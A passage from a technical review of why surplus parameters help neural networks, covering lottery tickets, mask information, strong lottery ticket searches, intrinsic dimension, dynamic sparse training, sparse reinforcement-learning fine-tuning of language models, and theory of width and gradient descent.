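Rearranging the mask always helped, but it closed only about a quarter of the gap on ImageNet and a third on CIFAR-100 at normal width. Adnan and colleagues attribute this to imperfect matching, since their method only approximates the best arrangement, which is computationally intractable to find for a whole network. Matching is more accurate in wide networks, where the rearranged mask also comes closer to the original ticket. But the mask also matters less in wide networks. A network 16 times as wide has roughly 256 times as many weights,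 so keeping 10% of them still leaves about 25 times as many as the full ResNet-20 has at normal width.

Applying the rearranged mask to B's initial random weights raised ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 88.5% to 88.6%. To work well, the mask had to be applied to weights from early in B's training, much as an ordinary ticket in a larger network has to be rewound.

Unlike tickets, these networks did not all relearn one solution. Predictions from five of them differed from one another on 10.7% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 3.5% for five tickets. Each was less accurate than a ticket, but the five combined reached 91.8% accuracy, slightly more than five combined tickets. A mask can therefore be useful even if retraining with it doesn't recover the network it came from.

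The importance of neuron order may also explain why signs are so effective. A mask with signs specifies which inputs excite a neuron and which inhibit it, so it gives each neuron a role and needs no matching.

### Counting the information in a mask

Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, offer an explanation for why nobody has found good masks without using the data extensively. If an engineer chooses a mask by looking at the data, its zeros and ones are themselves learned quantities, and a fair count of the network's parameters should include them. They define

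effective parameters ≈ weights kept + I(mask; data)

The second term is the mutual information between the mask and the training data, which is the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. It is zero for a mask chosen at random. For any mask, it can't exceed the number of bits needed to specify which weights remain. If a share s of N weights survives, that limit is about

N × [s log₂(1/s) + (1 − s) log₂(1/(1 − s))]

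For a network with a million weights, this gives:

| Share kept | Weights kept | Most information the mask can hold | Effective parameters, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 469,000 bits | 569,000 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 286,000 bits | 336,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 81,000 bits | 91,000 |

A mask learned from the data can make a network's effective parameter count up to 5.7 times the number of weights kept when 10% are kept, and up to 9.1 times when 1% are kept. If the network is pruned at random before training, its effective parameter count is just the number of weights kept.

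The table overstates the mask's share because it counts each weight and each bit of the mask as one unit. In the full theorem, each weight counts as a number of bits that depends on the range of the weights, how strongly they affect the output and the precision required. If each weight counted as ten bits, the 50,000 weights in the second row would count as 500,000 bits, and the mask could add at most 57% to that total.

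Kumar and colleagues connect this count to performance through an earlier theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke. Suppose a network trains on n examples, each consisting of d numbers, and the labels contain some random noise. If the network fits the examples so closely that it must have memorized some of the noise, then

steepness ≥ constant × √(n × d ÷ effective parameters)

Steepness here is the most the output can change for a given small change in the input. Cutting the effective parameter count to a quarter doubles the minimum steepness, and a very steep function is unlikely to be reliable on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke used the ordinary parameter count, and Kumar and colleagues proved that the effective count can replace it.

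This would explain how tickets can exist even though nobody can find them with little computation. Trying every possible mask on the untrained network and keeping the best would avoid training the full network, but testing the masks on the data would still put information about the data into the chosen mask. By the theorem, any mask that makes a very sparse network fit noisy data smoothly must contain such information.

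Kumar and colleagues could compute the mutual information directly only for a tiny network. For larger networks, they measured how many noisy training examples each pruned network could memorize. At the same number of weights, networks with masks from iterative pruning memorized more than those pruned before training by SNIP, GraSP or SynFlow. This fits the theory, though a mask could also increase capacity by leaving the layers better connected.

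The theorem states a necessary condition, so a large effective count doesn't guarantee success. A mask that only encoded some of the training data would have a high count and be useless. The learned masks in the ResNet-50 experiment could hold far more bits than the signs, yet without the signs they were no better than random masks. The theorem also doesn't apply to language models that see each piece of text only once, because they don't fit their training data below the noise level.

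### Feature codes in a toy network

These results don't show what the mask and weights represent. Alon Bebchuk and Nir Shavit studied this question in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, using a network small enough to interpret directly. The network detects whether all the inputs are on in at least one of several groups of four. The inputs pass through a mixing step, which stands in for the earlier layers of a deep network, and then through one hidden layer. Multiplying the weights of the mixing step by those of the hidden layer shows how each hidden neuron responds to each original input.

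After training, these responses form recognizable patterns, which Bebchuk and Shavit call codes. A neuron that counts as evidence for a group responds positively to all four of its inputs, while one that counts as evidence against the group responds positively to one and negatively to the other three. The distance to a code is the number of responses with the wrong sign, so responses of 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5 are at a distance of 1 from the all-positive code.

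The compared networks had equal numbers of weights in the hidden layer. The ticket's mask came from a trained 32-neuron network. The last column shows how many of the places that ended up with a code were at most one sign away from it before the final training.

| Hidden layer | Weights | Accuracy | Close to a code at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, full | 256 | 70.7% | 61% |
| 32 neurons, random mask | 256 | 73.6% | 55% |
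| 32 neurons, ticket from initial weights | 256 | 76.7% | 69% |
| 32 neurons, ticket from epoch 10 | 256 | 76.9% | 79% |
| 32 neurons, full | 512 | 77.1% | 59% |

The ticket nearly matches the full network while using half the weights. In both the ticket and the random mask, about 37% of all places are near-codes, meaning they are within one sign of a code. The difference is that the ticket's near-codes are in the places where codes later form.

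But those places are not fixed. When Bebchuk and Shavit retrained a ticket, a code from the full network often reappeared on a different neuron. Training tended to reject promising near-codes on neurons that already had many others, probably because codes on the same neuron interfere with one another. They conclude that a ticket preserves a compatible family of codes, and that it matters much less which neuron holds each code. Adnan and colleagues' result fits this account, since their mask became more useful once they stopped treating a neuron's position as meaningful.

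To test the account, Bebchuk and Shavit built masks by looking for places that were close to a code, or that moved toward one early in training. In most comparisons, these masks gave higher accuracy and recovered more codes than masks based on SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow or weight size. The advantage over weight size was narrow for accuracy and shrank as the full network trained, because the important weights grew large.

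These probes work only because the researchers know which codes to look for. Even after finding a promising place, they still have to choose individual weights, and the mixing step makes each weight affect a neuron's response to many inputs at once. At 256 neurons, all the selection methods approached perfect accuracy, so the larger tests give little evidence about which one is right. Bebchuk and Shavit compare their finding to a cancer cure that works in mice. Nobody knows the corresponding codes for an image classifier or a language model.

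### How much was there at the start?

In small networks, much of the ticket is already present in the initial weights. Zhou and colleagues preserved the signs of the original random weights, and most of the toy ticket's codes started close to where they ended up. Training the full network mainly identifies which weights to keep.

This is not true of ResNet-50, where Gadhikar and colleagues found that about half of the surviving weights ended with a different sign from the one they started with, as would happen by chance. The initial signs were therefore nearly useless, and the useful ones had to be learned during training. Most of the sign changes came in the first ten epochs, and the signs from epoch 30 already recovered the final accuracy.

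The many rounds of training and pruning seem less essential than this early phase. Arora and Teuscher's search needs only brief dense training, yet with 1.4% of ResNet-20's weights kept, it reached 80.3% accuracy, close to the 80.9% of iterative pruning with rewinding and far above SynFlow's 70.2%. Unlike SynFlow, the search uses the training data to choose the mask, so its advantage over SynFlow is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' argument.

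## Must the surplus parameters be trained, or only be present?

Most of a network's parameters can stay frozen during training, but then some other learning has to compensate. A search can find a good subnetwork in a random network without changing any weights, and reinforcement learning can improve a language model by adjusting a random 1% of its weights. But the search requires learning which weights to keep, and the language model has already been pretrained with all its weights free to change.

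This section distinguishes the number of parameters a network contains during training, the number of values training can adjust independently, and the number of parameters the finished network uses. If an engineer trains a network with 25 million weights and prunes it to 5 million, the first two counts are 25 million and the third is 5 million. In most of the experiments below, the first two counts differ.

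### Searching a random network

A strong lottery ticket is a subnetwork of a random network that performs a task with no weight training at all, whereas a winning ticket still has to train. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, introduced a search for such subnetworks called edge-popup:

1. Give the network random weights, which never change, and give each weight a random score.
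2. Run a batch of examples through the network using only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, such as the top 30%.
3. Update the scores of all the weights, including those not in use, and go back to step 2.

For a weight w that leads from neuron u to neuron v, the update is

new score = old score − α × (slope of the loss for v's input) × (u's output) × w

where α is the learning rate. Suppose the slope is −2, so the loss would fall if v's input rose. If u outputs 0.5 and w is 0.3, the weight would add 0.15 to v's input, which helps, and its score rises by 0.3α. A weight that helps on many batches eventually enters the subnetwork. Ramanujan and colleagues prove that when one weight replaces another in this way, the loss on that batch falls, provided it is smooth enough.

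They tested the search on ImageNet:

| Network | Weights present | Weights used | What training adjusted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | 21.8 million | Weights | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 25 million | Weights | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 7.6 million | Scores | 68.6% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69 million | 69 million | Weights | 78.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69 million | 20.6 million | Scores | 73.3% |

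The untrained subnetwork of the Wide ResNet-50 was as accurate as a trained ResNet-34 of similar size, though much less accurate than the trained Wide ResNet-50. The random weights in these subnetworks had the same absolute value within each layer, and only their signs were random. When the absolute values varied too, the Wide ResNet-50 subnetwork reached only 68.0% accuracy.

The weights that the search leaves out also matter. On CIFAR-10, Ramanujan and colleagues widened a network but kept the number of weights in the subnetwork fixed, and accuracy still rose. The wider network gave the search more weights to choose from.

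However, edge-popup trains a score for every weight, including the surplus ones, so the network still learns through its mask even though the weights stay random. For the Wide ResNet-50, that is 69 million scores, about three times the number of weights in a ResNet-34. By the earlier formula for the information in a mask, a mask that keeps 30% of the Wide ResNet-50's weights can hold up to 61 million bits.

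The same is true of a newer search by Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*. Their method multiplies each frozen weight by a gate:

gate = max(0, min(1, μ + noise))

Gradient descent adjusts μ. As in Concrete Ticket Search, the mask is soft during training and a penalty reduces the number of weights kept. Fresh random noise at each step can reopen a closed gate. After training, the method turns off the noise and keeps the weights whose μ is above zero.

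On CIFAR-10, this search found a subnetwork that had 88% accuracy with 9.5% of a Wide ResNet-50's weights. Tsayag and Lindenbaum report the same accuracy for edge-popup with 50% of the weights. In an ordinary ResNet-50 they reached 83.1% with 8.5% of the weights, about ten points below the trained ResNet-50 in Liu, Sun and colleagues' experiments. Their untrained subnetwork of Swin-T, a transformer-based image classifier, had 80% accuracy with half the weights, compared with 87.3% for the trained network.

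### Why good subnetworks exist

In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved that a sufficiently wide random network contains strong lottery tickets. For any target network with l layers and weights of limited size, a random network with 2l layers and enough width very probably contains a subnetwork whose output differs from the target's by at most ε on every input with norm at most 1.

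Because the random network is twice as deep, it can approximate each target weight with a path through an extra neuron. The product of the path's two random weights has to be close to the target weight. Since ReLU blocks negative values, the construction uses one path for positive inputs and another for negative ones. The chance that a random path is accurate enough is roughly proportional to the permitted error, so making the error ten times smaller takes about ten times as many candidate paths.

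Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, needed far fewer candidates because they added several random weights together. Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the network offers five random numbers:

0.83, −0.61, 0.52, −0.36, 0.24

The closest single number is 0.24, which is off by 0.13. But if the mask keeps the first four numbers and removes the last, their sum is

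0.83 − 0.61 + 0.52 − 0.36 = 0.38

which is off by only 0.01. Five numbers have 32 subsets, and every further number doubles that total. The number of random weights needed for an error of ε therefore grows like log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. With the constant that Pensia and colleagues used in their experiment, making the error ten times smaller takes about ten more random numbers per weight, however small the error already is.

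For a whole target network with l layers of d neurons, the random network has to be wider than the target by a factor of about

C × log(d² × l ÷ ε)

where C is a constant and the permitted chance of failure is also ε. The term d² × l is roughly the number of weights in the target, and it appears because their errors add up, so each weight has to be more accurate. With ten layers of 1,000 neurons and ε = 0.01, the natural logarithm is 20.7. If the target has 2,000 neurons per layer, it is 22.1, so the factor rises by only 7%.

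Pensia and colleagues also show that shallow networks can't do much better. A random network with N weights has 2ᴺ possible masks. Approximating every linear function with d inputs and d outputs takes on the order of (1/ε) to the power d² different subnetworks, so N must be at least proportional to d² × log(1/ε).

*A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) extended the theory to weights that can take only a limited set of values, as on real hardware. It proved that the chance of failure falls exponentially as the random network gets wider.

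These theorems don't provide a way to learn, because choosing the right subset requires already knowing the target weight. Pensia and colleagues first trained a digit classifier with 397,000 weights. They then used a solver to rebuild each weight by choosing from about 21 random numbers, which took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. The resulting network had the same accuracy, 97.19%, but used 3.7 million random coefficients, about nine for each trained weight.

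Without a known target, the search for a subnetwork can be extremely hard. Malach and colleagues point out that an efficient method for always finding the best subnetwork would also find the best small trained network, which is believed to be intractable in the worst case. Edge-popup works well on images but isn't guaranteed to find the best subnetwork.

The mask's ability to remove individual weights also matters. Malach and colleagues show that removing only whole neurons from a random two-layer network is no more powerful than training just its second layer, and that such training can't efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron. The existence results also mean that a network that never learned a task can contain a subnetwork that performs it, which complicates the interpretation of circuits.

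### Moving all the weights in a few directions

Training can also move every weight while making only a few independent choices. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, did this by setting a network's D weights to

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the list of random starting weights, z is a list of d trainable numbers that start at zero, and P is a fixed random table with D rows and d columns. Changing one number in z shifts all D weights in fixed random proportions. Li and colleagues increased d until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training, and called that value of d the intrinsic dimension.

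| Task | Network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 | 0.4% |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 | 4.7% |
| Digits with random labels (memorization) | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 | 20% |
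| ImageNet | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | Over 500,000 | Over 40% |

The intrinsic dimension hardly depended on the size of the network. Among 20 fully connected networks for handwritten digits, the largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33.

Li and colleagues explain this with a toy problem. Suppose 1,000 weights form ten groups of 100, and each group has to add up to a given total. That is ten conditions, so from any solution there are 990 independent directions in which the weights can move without breaking it. In general,

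number of weights = intrinsic dimension + dimension of the set of solutions

If a larger network faces no additional conditions, each extra weight adds one dimension to the set of solutions. Training can then find a solution even if it explores only a small random slice of the weight space. In three dimensions, for example, a random line almost always meets a given plane but almost never meets a given line.

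Surplus weights can therefore help even if training can't adjust them independently. Li and colleagues also trained 1,000 small fully connected networks on digits in the ordinary way. At most levels of accuracy, even the smallest successful network had more trainable numbers than a larger network restricted to a random slice. The difference was less consistent for convolutional networks, some of which did about as well as the slices.

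The 90% threshold makes the intrinsic dimension look small. When Li and colleagues required the full performance of ordinary training, the dimension varied widely and was sometimes almost as large as the number of weights. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that the measured value also depends on the tolerance and the optimizer. In its experiments, pruned and fine-tuned networks often reached a low loss with fewer parameters than random slices needed.

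The finished network still computes with all its weights. An engineer can store the digit classifier as 750 numbers and two random seeds, but must reconstruct all 199,210 weights to run it.

### Training a few weights at a time

Dynamic sparse training keeps the number of weights small throughout but changes which connections exist. The best-known method is RigL, which Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Rigging the Lottery*. It starts with a random sparse network and trains it normally, except that every 100 steps or so it does the following in each layer:

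1. Delete a fraction of the existing weights, choosing those closest to zero.
2. Compute the slope of the loss for every missing connection.
3. Add the same number of connections where the slopes are steepest, with starting weights of zero.

The new connections don't change the output at first, but they are the ones that should reduce the loss fastest. The fraction replaced starts at 30% and shrinks, and the replacements stop about three quarters of the way through training.

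Evci and colleagues compared RigL with other ways to train a small ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The full network reached 76.8%.

| Method | 20% of weights | 10% of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random connections | 70.6 | 65.8 |
| Smaller ordinary network | 72.1 | 68.9 |
| SET (adds connections at random) | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| RigL | 74.6 | 72.0 |
| Gradual pruning of the full network | 75.6 | 73.9 |
| Smaller ordinary network, five times as long | 73.9 | 71.3 |
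| RigL, five times as long | 76.6 | 75.7 |

With normal training time, starting from the full network works better. With five times as many steps, RigL almost matches the full network at 20% of the weights, but this takes 14% more computation than training the full network once. Longer training also helps the smaller ordinary network, but it stays 2.7 points behind RigL at 20% of the weights and 4.4 points behind at 10%. *[Reproducibility Report] Rigging the Lottery* (2021) reproduced RigL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to within 0.1% and also found that RigL can match or exceed iterative pruning when trained longer.

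Liu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Do We Actually Need Dense Over-Parameterization?*, argue that such a network is overparameterized over time. They measure this by

share explored = connections that existed at any point in training ÷ connections in the full network

A sparse network that keeps the same 20% of its connections throughout training explores only that 20%. Liu and colleagues changed RigL's settings so that it explored more connections and gave each one more time to train. With 20% of ResNet-50's weights present at any moment and twice the usual training time, their version explored 97% of the connections and reached 76.9% accuracy. This matched the full network and took 84% of its training computation. With 10% of the weights, it explored 89% of the connections and reached 75.5%.

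Longer training explains only part of the gain. In smaller networks, Liu and colleagues trained for the same extended time but stopped changing the connections after the usual number of epochs, and accuracy was much lower. Exploration alone wasn't enough either, since some networks explored all the possible connections but did much worse than a fixed sparse network when connections were replaced too often. A new weight starts at zero, so it needs time to grow before the next round of deletions.

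A network can therefore learn without ever being dense, but in these experiments it needed to try many more connections than it kept. RigL also periodically computes gradients for all the missing connections, so it gets some information from the full network. SET doesn't do this, and its accuracy on ResNet-50 leveled off at around 75% even with extended training. On a small fully connected network, SET eventually overtook RigL, probably because it explored more connections.

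The final connections are not enough on their own. Evci and colleagues report that RigL's solutions are not lottery tickets. This fits Gadhikar and colleagues' finding that RigL's final mask does worse when training restarts with random weights.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

After pretraining, developers often improve a language model with reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a high reward more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after this stage. Training could change every weight, but most stayed the same. Reinforcement learning changed 31.5% of the weights in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, 14% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and 4.8% in the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3. The changes were spread over nearly all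 the layers. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, changed 85–94% of the weights.

These figures count a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. The models also store their weights in a 16-bit format, in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so rounding may have erased small changes that training made to some weights.

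Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. With one method, the model scored 72.2% on 500 mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% when all weights could change. With another, the average over five tests was 41.9%, compared with 40.3%. The first difference is 12 problems, so it may be due to chance. The final weights were also nearly identical to those from full training. But choosing the weights this way requires a full training run first, as does finding a winning ticket.

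The choice of which weights to train may not matter much. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) froze a random 99% of the weights in versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, then trained the rest by reinforcement learning on mathematics and alphabetical sorting. They tried 20 random selections of weights to train, and nearly all of them matched or exceeded full training, although any two selections had almost no weights in common.

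| Share of weights trained | Number in the 1.5-billion model | Result compared with full training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 million | Equal or better |
| 0.05% | 770,000 | Between slightly worse and better |
| 0.01% | 150,000 | Much worse |
| 0.001% | 15,000 | Collapse |

Training a random 1% of the weights required a learning rate 100 times as high as full training, and runs collapsed more often. Training only the first or last layer worked less well than training this random subset.

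Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning runs with different random seeds changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance. So reinforcement learning tends to change certain weights, but Adewuyi and colleagues' results suggest that it can also work by changing others.

Adewuyi and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning changes a model's behavior only slightly at each step, so only a few directions in the space of weights matter, and almost any large enough random selection of weights can move the model along them. They estimate about 44 such directions for the smaller model on the sorting task, but they calculated this from 150 slope measurements, which could not have revealed more than 150 directions. The estimate also doesn't explain why training needs so many more weights than directions. That model's performance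 dropped sharply at around 49,000 trainable weights, more than a thousand times the estimated number of directions.

These fine-tuning results don't show that a model could be pretrained by training only 1% of its weights. The frozen 99% still take part in every computation, and they hold what the model learned when all its weights were being trained. Adewuyi and colleagues attribute the redundancy to pretraining, which they think spreads knowledge across the parameters. A network that starts from random weights has no such knowledge to adjust. Li and colleagues' networks started from random weights, and 0.4% of the dimensions were enough for a modest score on handwritten digits, but ImageNet took more than 40%. A direct test would be to freeze a random 99% of a language model's weights at their initial values and pretrain the rest, which neither of the fine-tuning studies did.

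## Why do surplus parameters help gradient descent find a solution?

Surplus parameters make it more likely that some neurons start out useful. They also remove many of the points where training would get stuck, and they reduce the number of examples needed to learn which inputs matter. Researchers have proved versions of these effects, but mostly for networks with one hidden layer and on artificial tasks. None of the proofs covers a language model, and some of the best known assume networks far wider than any that exist.

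### Hard in the worst case

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1989 that training a network of a fixed, small size is NP-hard in some cases, as Noy, Xu and colleagues (2021) recount in *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*. A fast method for solving every instance of an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody knows one. The result concerns the worst case, so typical instances may still be easy.

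Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, point out that a network's size doesn't have to be fixed before searching for its best weights. Suppose there are N training examples, the last hidden layer has at least N neurons, and the hidden layers have random weights that are never trained. Each example then produces its own list of outputs from the last hidden layer, and because the neurons are nonlinear, these N lists are almost certainly linearly independent. Fitting the examples only requires solving N linear equations for at least N output weights, which is easy. A network this large will overfit, as Livni and colleagues stress, but the same fitting problem can become easier as the network grows.

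Extra size does not make every task learnable. Under certain cryptographic and complexity assumptions, no efficient method can learn everything that a fairly small two-layer network can represent, even by training a larger one. An explanation of why surplus parameters help therefore has to include assumptions about the task or the starting weights.

### Neurons that start in the right direction

The smallest case with a full proof is a version of XOR with two inputs, each 1 or −1, where the answer is 1 if the inputs are equal and −1 if they differ. Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, trained a network with k positive neurons, whose outputs it adds, and k negative neurons, whose outputs it subtracts. Only the input weights change during training. The smallest network of this kind that can represent XOR has k = 2, or four neurons, one for each of the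 four possible input pairs.

The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are opposites, so a positive neuron with random weights responds to exactly one of them. The network needs a positive neuron for each. If it has only two, there is a ½ chance that both respond to the same input and neither responds to the other. As in the earlier two-neuron network, gradient descent can't repair this. The same is true of the two negative neurons with (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Brutzkus and Globerson prove that training the four-neuron network therefore succeeds with a probability of at most ½ × ½ = ¼.

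With k neurons of each kind, the chance that every input starts with a suitable neuron is

(1 − 2^(1−k))²

This probability is 56% for k = 3, 88% for k = 5 and 99.6% for k = 10. For k above 16, Brutzkus and Globerson prove that gradient descent succeeds with at least 99.7% probability. In their experiment, a network with 100 neurons (k = 50) learned XOR, while the four-neuron network got stuck.

All the positive neurons that start by responding to (1, 1) end up pointing close to that direction, so they become near-copies of one another and the surplus ones learn nothing new. Neurons also cluster this way in wide networks trained on a linear target.

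Missing directions can also cause errors that don't show up in the training loss. Brutzkus and Globerson extended the task to a long input made of many pairs, where the answer is 1 if any pair is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Four neurons can still represent this rule. But because most positive examples contain several patterns, a small network can fit all its training examples with detectors for only some of them. It then fails on new inputs that contain only a pattern it missed. Wider networks had a lower test error, even among runs that fitted the training data perfectly.

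A small network can fail even if gradient descent minimizes its training loss perfectly, because the parameters with the lowest loss can generalize poorly. In *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025) construct data on which some network of a given width is 99% accurate, yet every network of that width that minimizes the training loss is at most 60% accurate. The data contain outliers, and a small network can fit them only by getting many ordinary examples wrong. A large enough network, given enough data, can fit both.

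### Dead ends with every neuron active

In the XOR network, training stops because some inputs activate no suitable neuron. Even when every neuron is active, training can get stuck at a spurious local minimum, a setting of the weights where every small change increases the loss, although other settings would give a lower loss.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, looked for spurious local minima under favorable conditions. The target is a sum of k ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors, and the trained network is a sum of n ReLU neurons. The inputs follow a normal distribution, so every neuron responds to half of them. The loss is the exact average over all possible inputs, so a shortage of data can't be the cause of failure.

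They ran gradient descent until it stopped at a point where the loss was clearly above zero and curved upward in every direction. A computed point is only approximately a minimum, so they used high-precision arithmetic to bound the slope, the curvature and the rate at which the curvature changes. These bounds prove that a true minimum lies within two millionths of the computed point. They proved that spurious minima exist when the network and the target have the same number of neurons, for every number from 6 to 20. The same holds for nearly all randomly chosen targets of these sizes if the number of inputs is large.

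Safran and Shamir then ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of k and n up to 20. With n = k, it often got stuck, especially in larger networks. With one extra neuron, it got stuck much less often, although they proved that spurious minima still exist for most of the larger sizes. With two or more extra neurons, it never got stuck.

That is a very small surplus. The pattern at smaller sizes suggests that 22 neurons would be enough for a target with 20. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) had already proved that the loss acquires several favorable properties as a network grows beyond the necessary size. *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (Girardin, Troiani and colleagues, 2026) states that networks whose neurons square their inputs have no spurious minima once they have at least as many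 neurons as inputs. No such guarantee exists for Safran and Shamir's ReLU networks, and the sizes they tested are tiny.

### Networks so wide that they become almost linear

The strongest guarantees for deep networks come from making them so wide that no weight has to move far. For small changes in the weights θ, a network's output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + sum over all weights of slopeᵢ(x) × (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)

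where slopeᵢ(x) is the slope of the output for weight i at the start of training. A very wide network can correct its output with a tiny change to each of its many weights, so the approximation stays accurate throughout training. The output is then linear in the weights, and the squared loss has the shape of a bowl with no dead ends. Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel regime. The slopes act as fixed features of the input, and training only decides how heavily to use each one.

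*When Expressivity Meets Trainability* (Zhang et al., 2022) explains why the proofs need so much width. Near the starting weights, the gradients for different examples are independent enough that training can correct any remaining error, and extra width keeps the weights in this region. In a narrower network, the weights can move far enough to reach a point where the gradients are no longer independent and training stops with a high loss.

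A narrower network could also represent a solution. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2N/D neurons are enough for a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function to fit N examples of D numbers each. For 50,000 examples of 1,000 numbers, that is 100 neurons. They also trained narrow networks with an added rule that keeps the weights inside a good region, and these did much better than networks trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Changing the training algorithm can therefore replace some of the width, although they did not prove that their method always converges.

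The guarantees for deep ReLU networks require enormous widths. An early proof required on the order of N²⁶ × L³⁸ neurons per layer, where N is the number of training examples and L is the number of layers, and a later one required N⁸ × L¹². Noy and colleagues calculated that even under the second requirement, a 1,001-layer network trained on ImageNet would have about 10¹⁷² parameters. They reduced the requirement to N² × L, using a modified network in which a separate set of random weights determines which neurons are active. This is much closer to practice, but ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so N² alone is about 1.6 trillion neurons per layer. These widths are sufficient but not necessary, and real networks train successfully with far fewer neurons.

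The fixed features are a bigger problem. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) explains that a network in the tangent kernel regime needs on the order of Dᵏ examples to learn the parity of k out of D bits, regardless of its width or training time. For 100 bits and k = 3, that is about a million examples, although a few dozen contain enough information to identify the three positions. Networks trained in practice do better because they change their features.

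Mean-field theory allows for such changes because it divides the sum of the neurons' outputs by the number of neurons, so individual neurons have to move a long way to affect the result. With infinitely many neurons, the network becomes a continuous cloud of weight vectors that moves during training. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved in 2018 that, under certain conditions, if the cloud initially covers every direction and training converges, then training reaches a global minimum. The covering condition resembles the one in the XOR network. The theorem does not establish how many neurons a finite network needs or how long training takes.

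### How training detects a sparse parity

Sparse parity is a useful test of these ideas because a partly correct guess about which bits are relevant predicts the answer no better than a completely wrong one. If each bit is written as 1 or −1, the answer y is the product of the k relevant bits. When k = 3 and a learner guesses two positions correctly and one incorrectly, the product of the guessed bits matches y exactly half of the time, the same as if all three positions were wrong.

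Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, showed that the slopes nevertheless contain a faint trace of the right positions. Take a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, and a loss that falls when the neuron's output agrees with y. The slope for the weight on bit xᵢ is

slopeᵢ = −average of (y × xᵢ × a)

where a is 1 if the bits add up to zero or more, so that the neuron is active, and 0 otherwise. If xᵢ is one of the relevant bits, multiplying y by xᵢ cancels it and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If xᵢ is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 bits. Whether the neuron is active is slightly correlated with both products, but more strongly with the shorter one.

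For 101 bits and k = 2, the slopes have a size of about 0.04 at the two relevant positions and about 0.0004 at the other 99. With 10,000 examples, the random error in each measured slope is about 0.007, so the relevant positions stand out clearly. For k = 4, the relevant slopes are only about 0.0004, so making them stand out as clearly takes roughly 10,000 times as many examples. In general, one such neuron needs on the order of D^(k−1) examples. This calculation works for even k, but for odd k the neuron needs a shifted threshold.

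Training takes many small steps instead of making one precise measurement, but their effect accumulates. For most of the run, the loss stays flat and the accuracy stays at chance while the weights on the relevant bits gradually diverge from the rest. Then the accuracy jumps. Barak and colleagues found strong evidence that training isn't a random search, even though the sudden jump makes it look like one. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of a million training runs did. The time to success also depended mainly on the network's starting weights and hardly at all on the random examples it saw.

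Barak and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with exactly k neurons, the minimum for representing the function. With up to 30 bits and k up to 4, these networks learned the task in at least 20% of runs at the best learning rate, provided that each step used at least 16 examples. So sparse parity does not strictly require surplus neurons when the supply of fresh examples is unlimited. Wider networks also succeeded with smaller batches. But for 40 bits and k = 3, extra width stopped reducing the training time beyond a certain point, whereas a parallel random search would have kept getting faster.

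### Trading width for data and luck

Surplus neurons matter more when examples are scarce. Edelman and colleagues prove that training fails for at least some choice of positions unless, up to logarithmic factors,

parameters × steps × examples ÷ probability of success > ½ × (number of possible choices)

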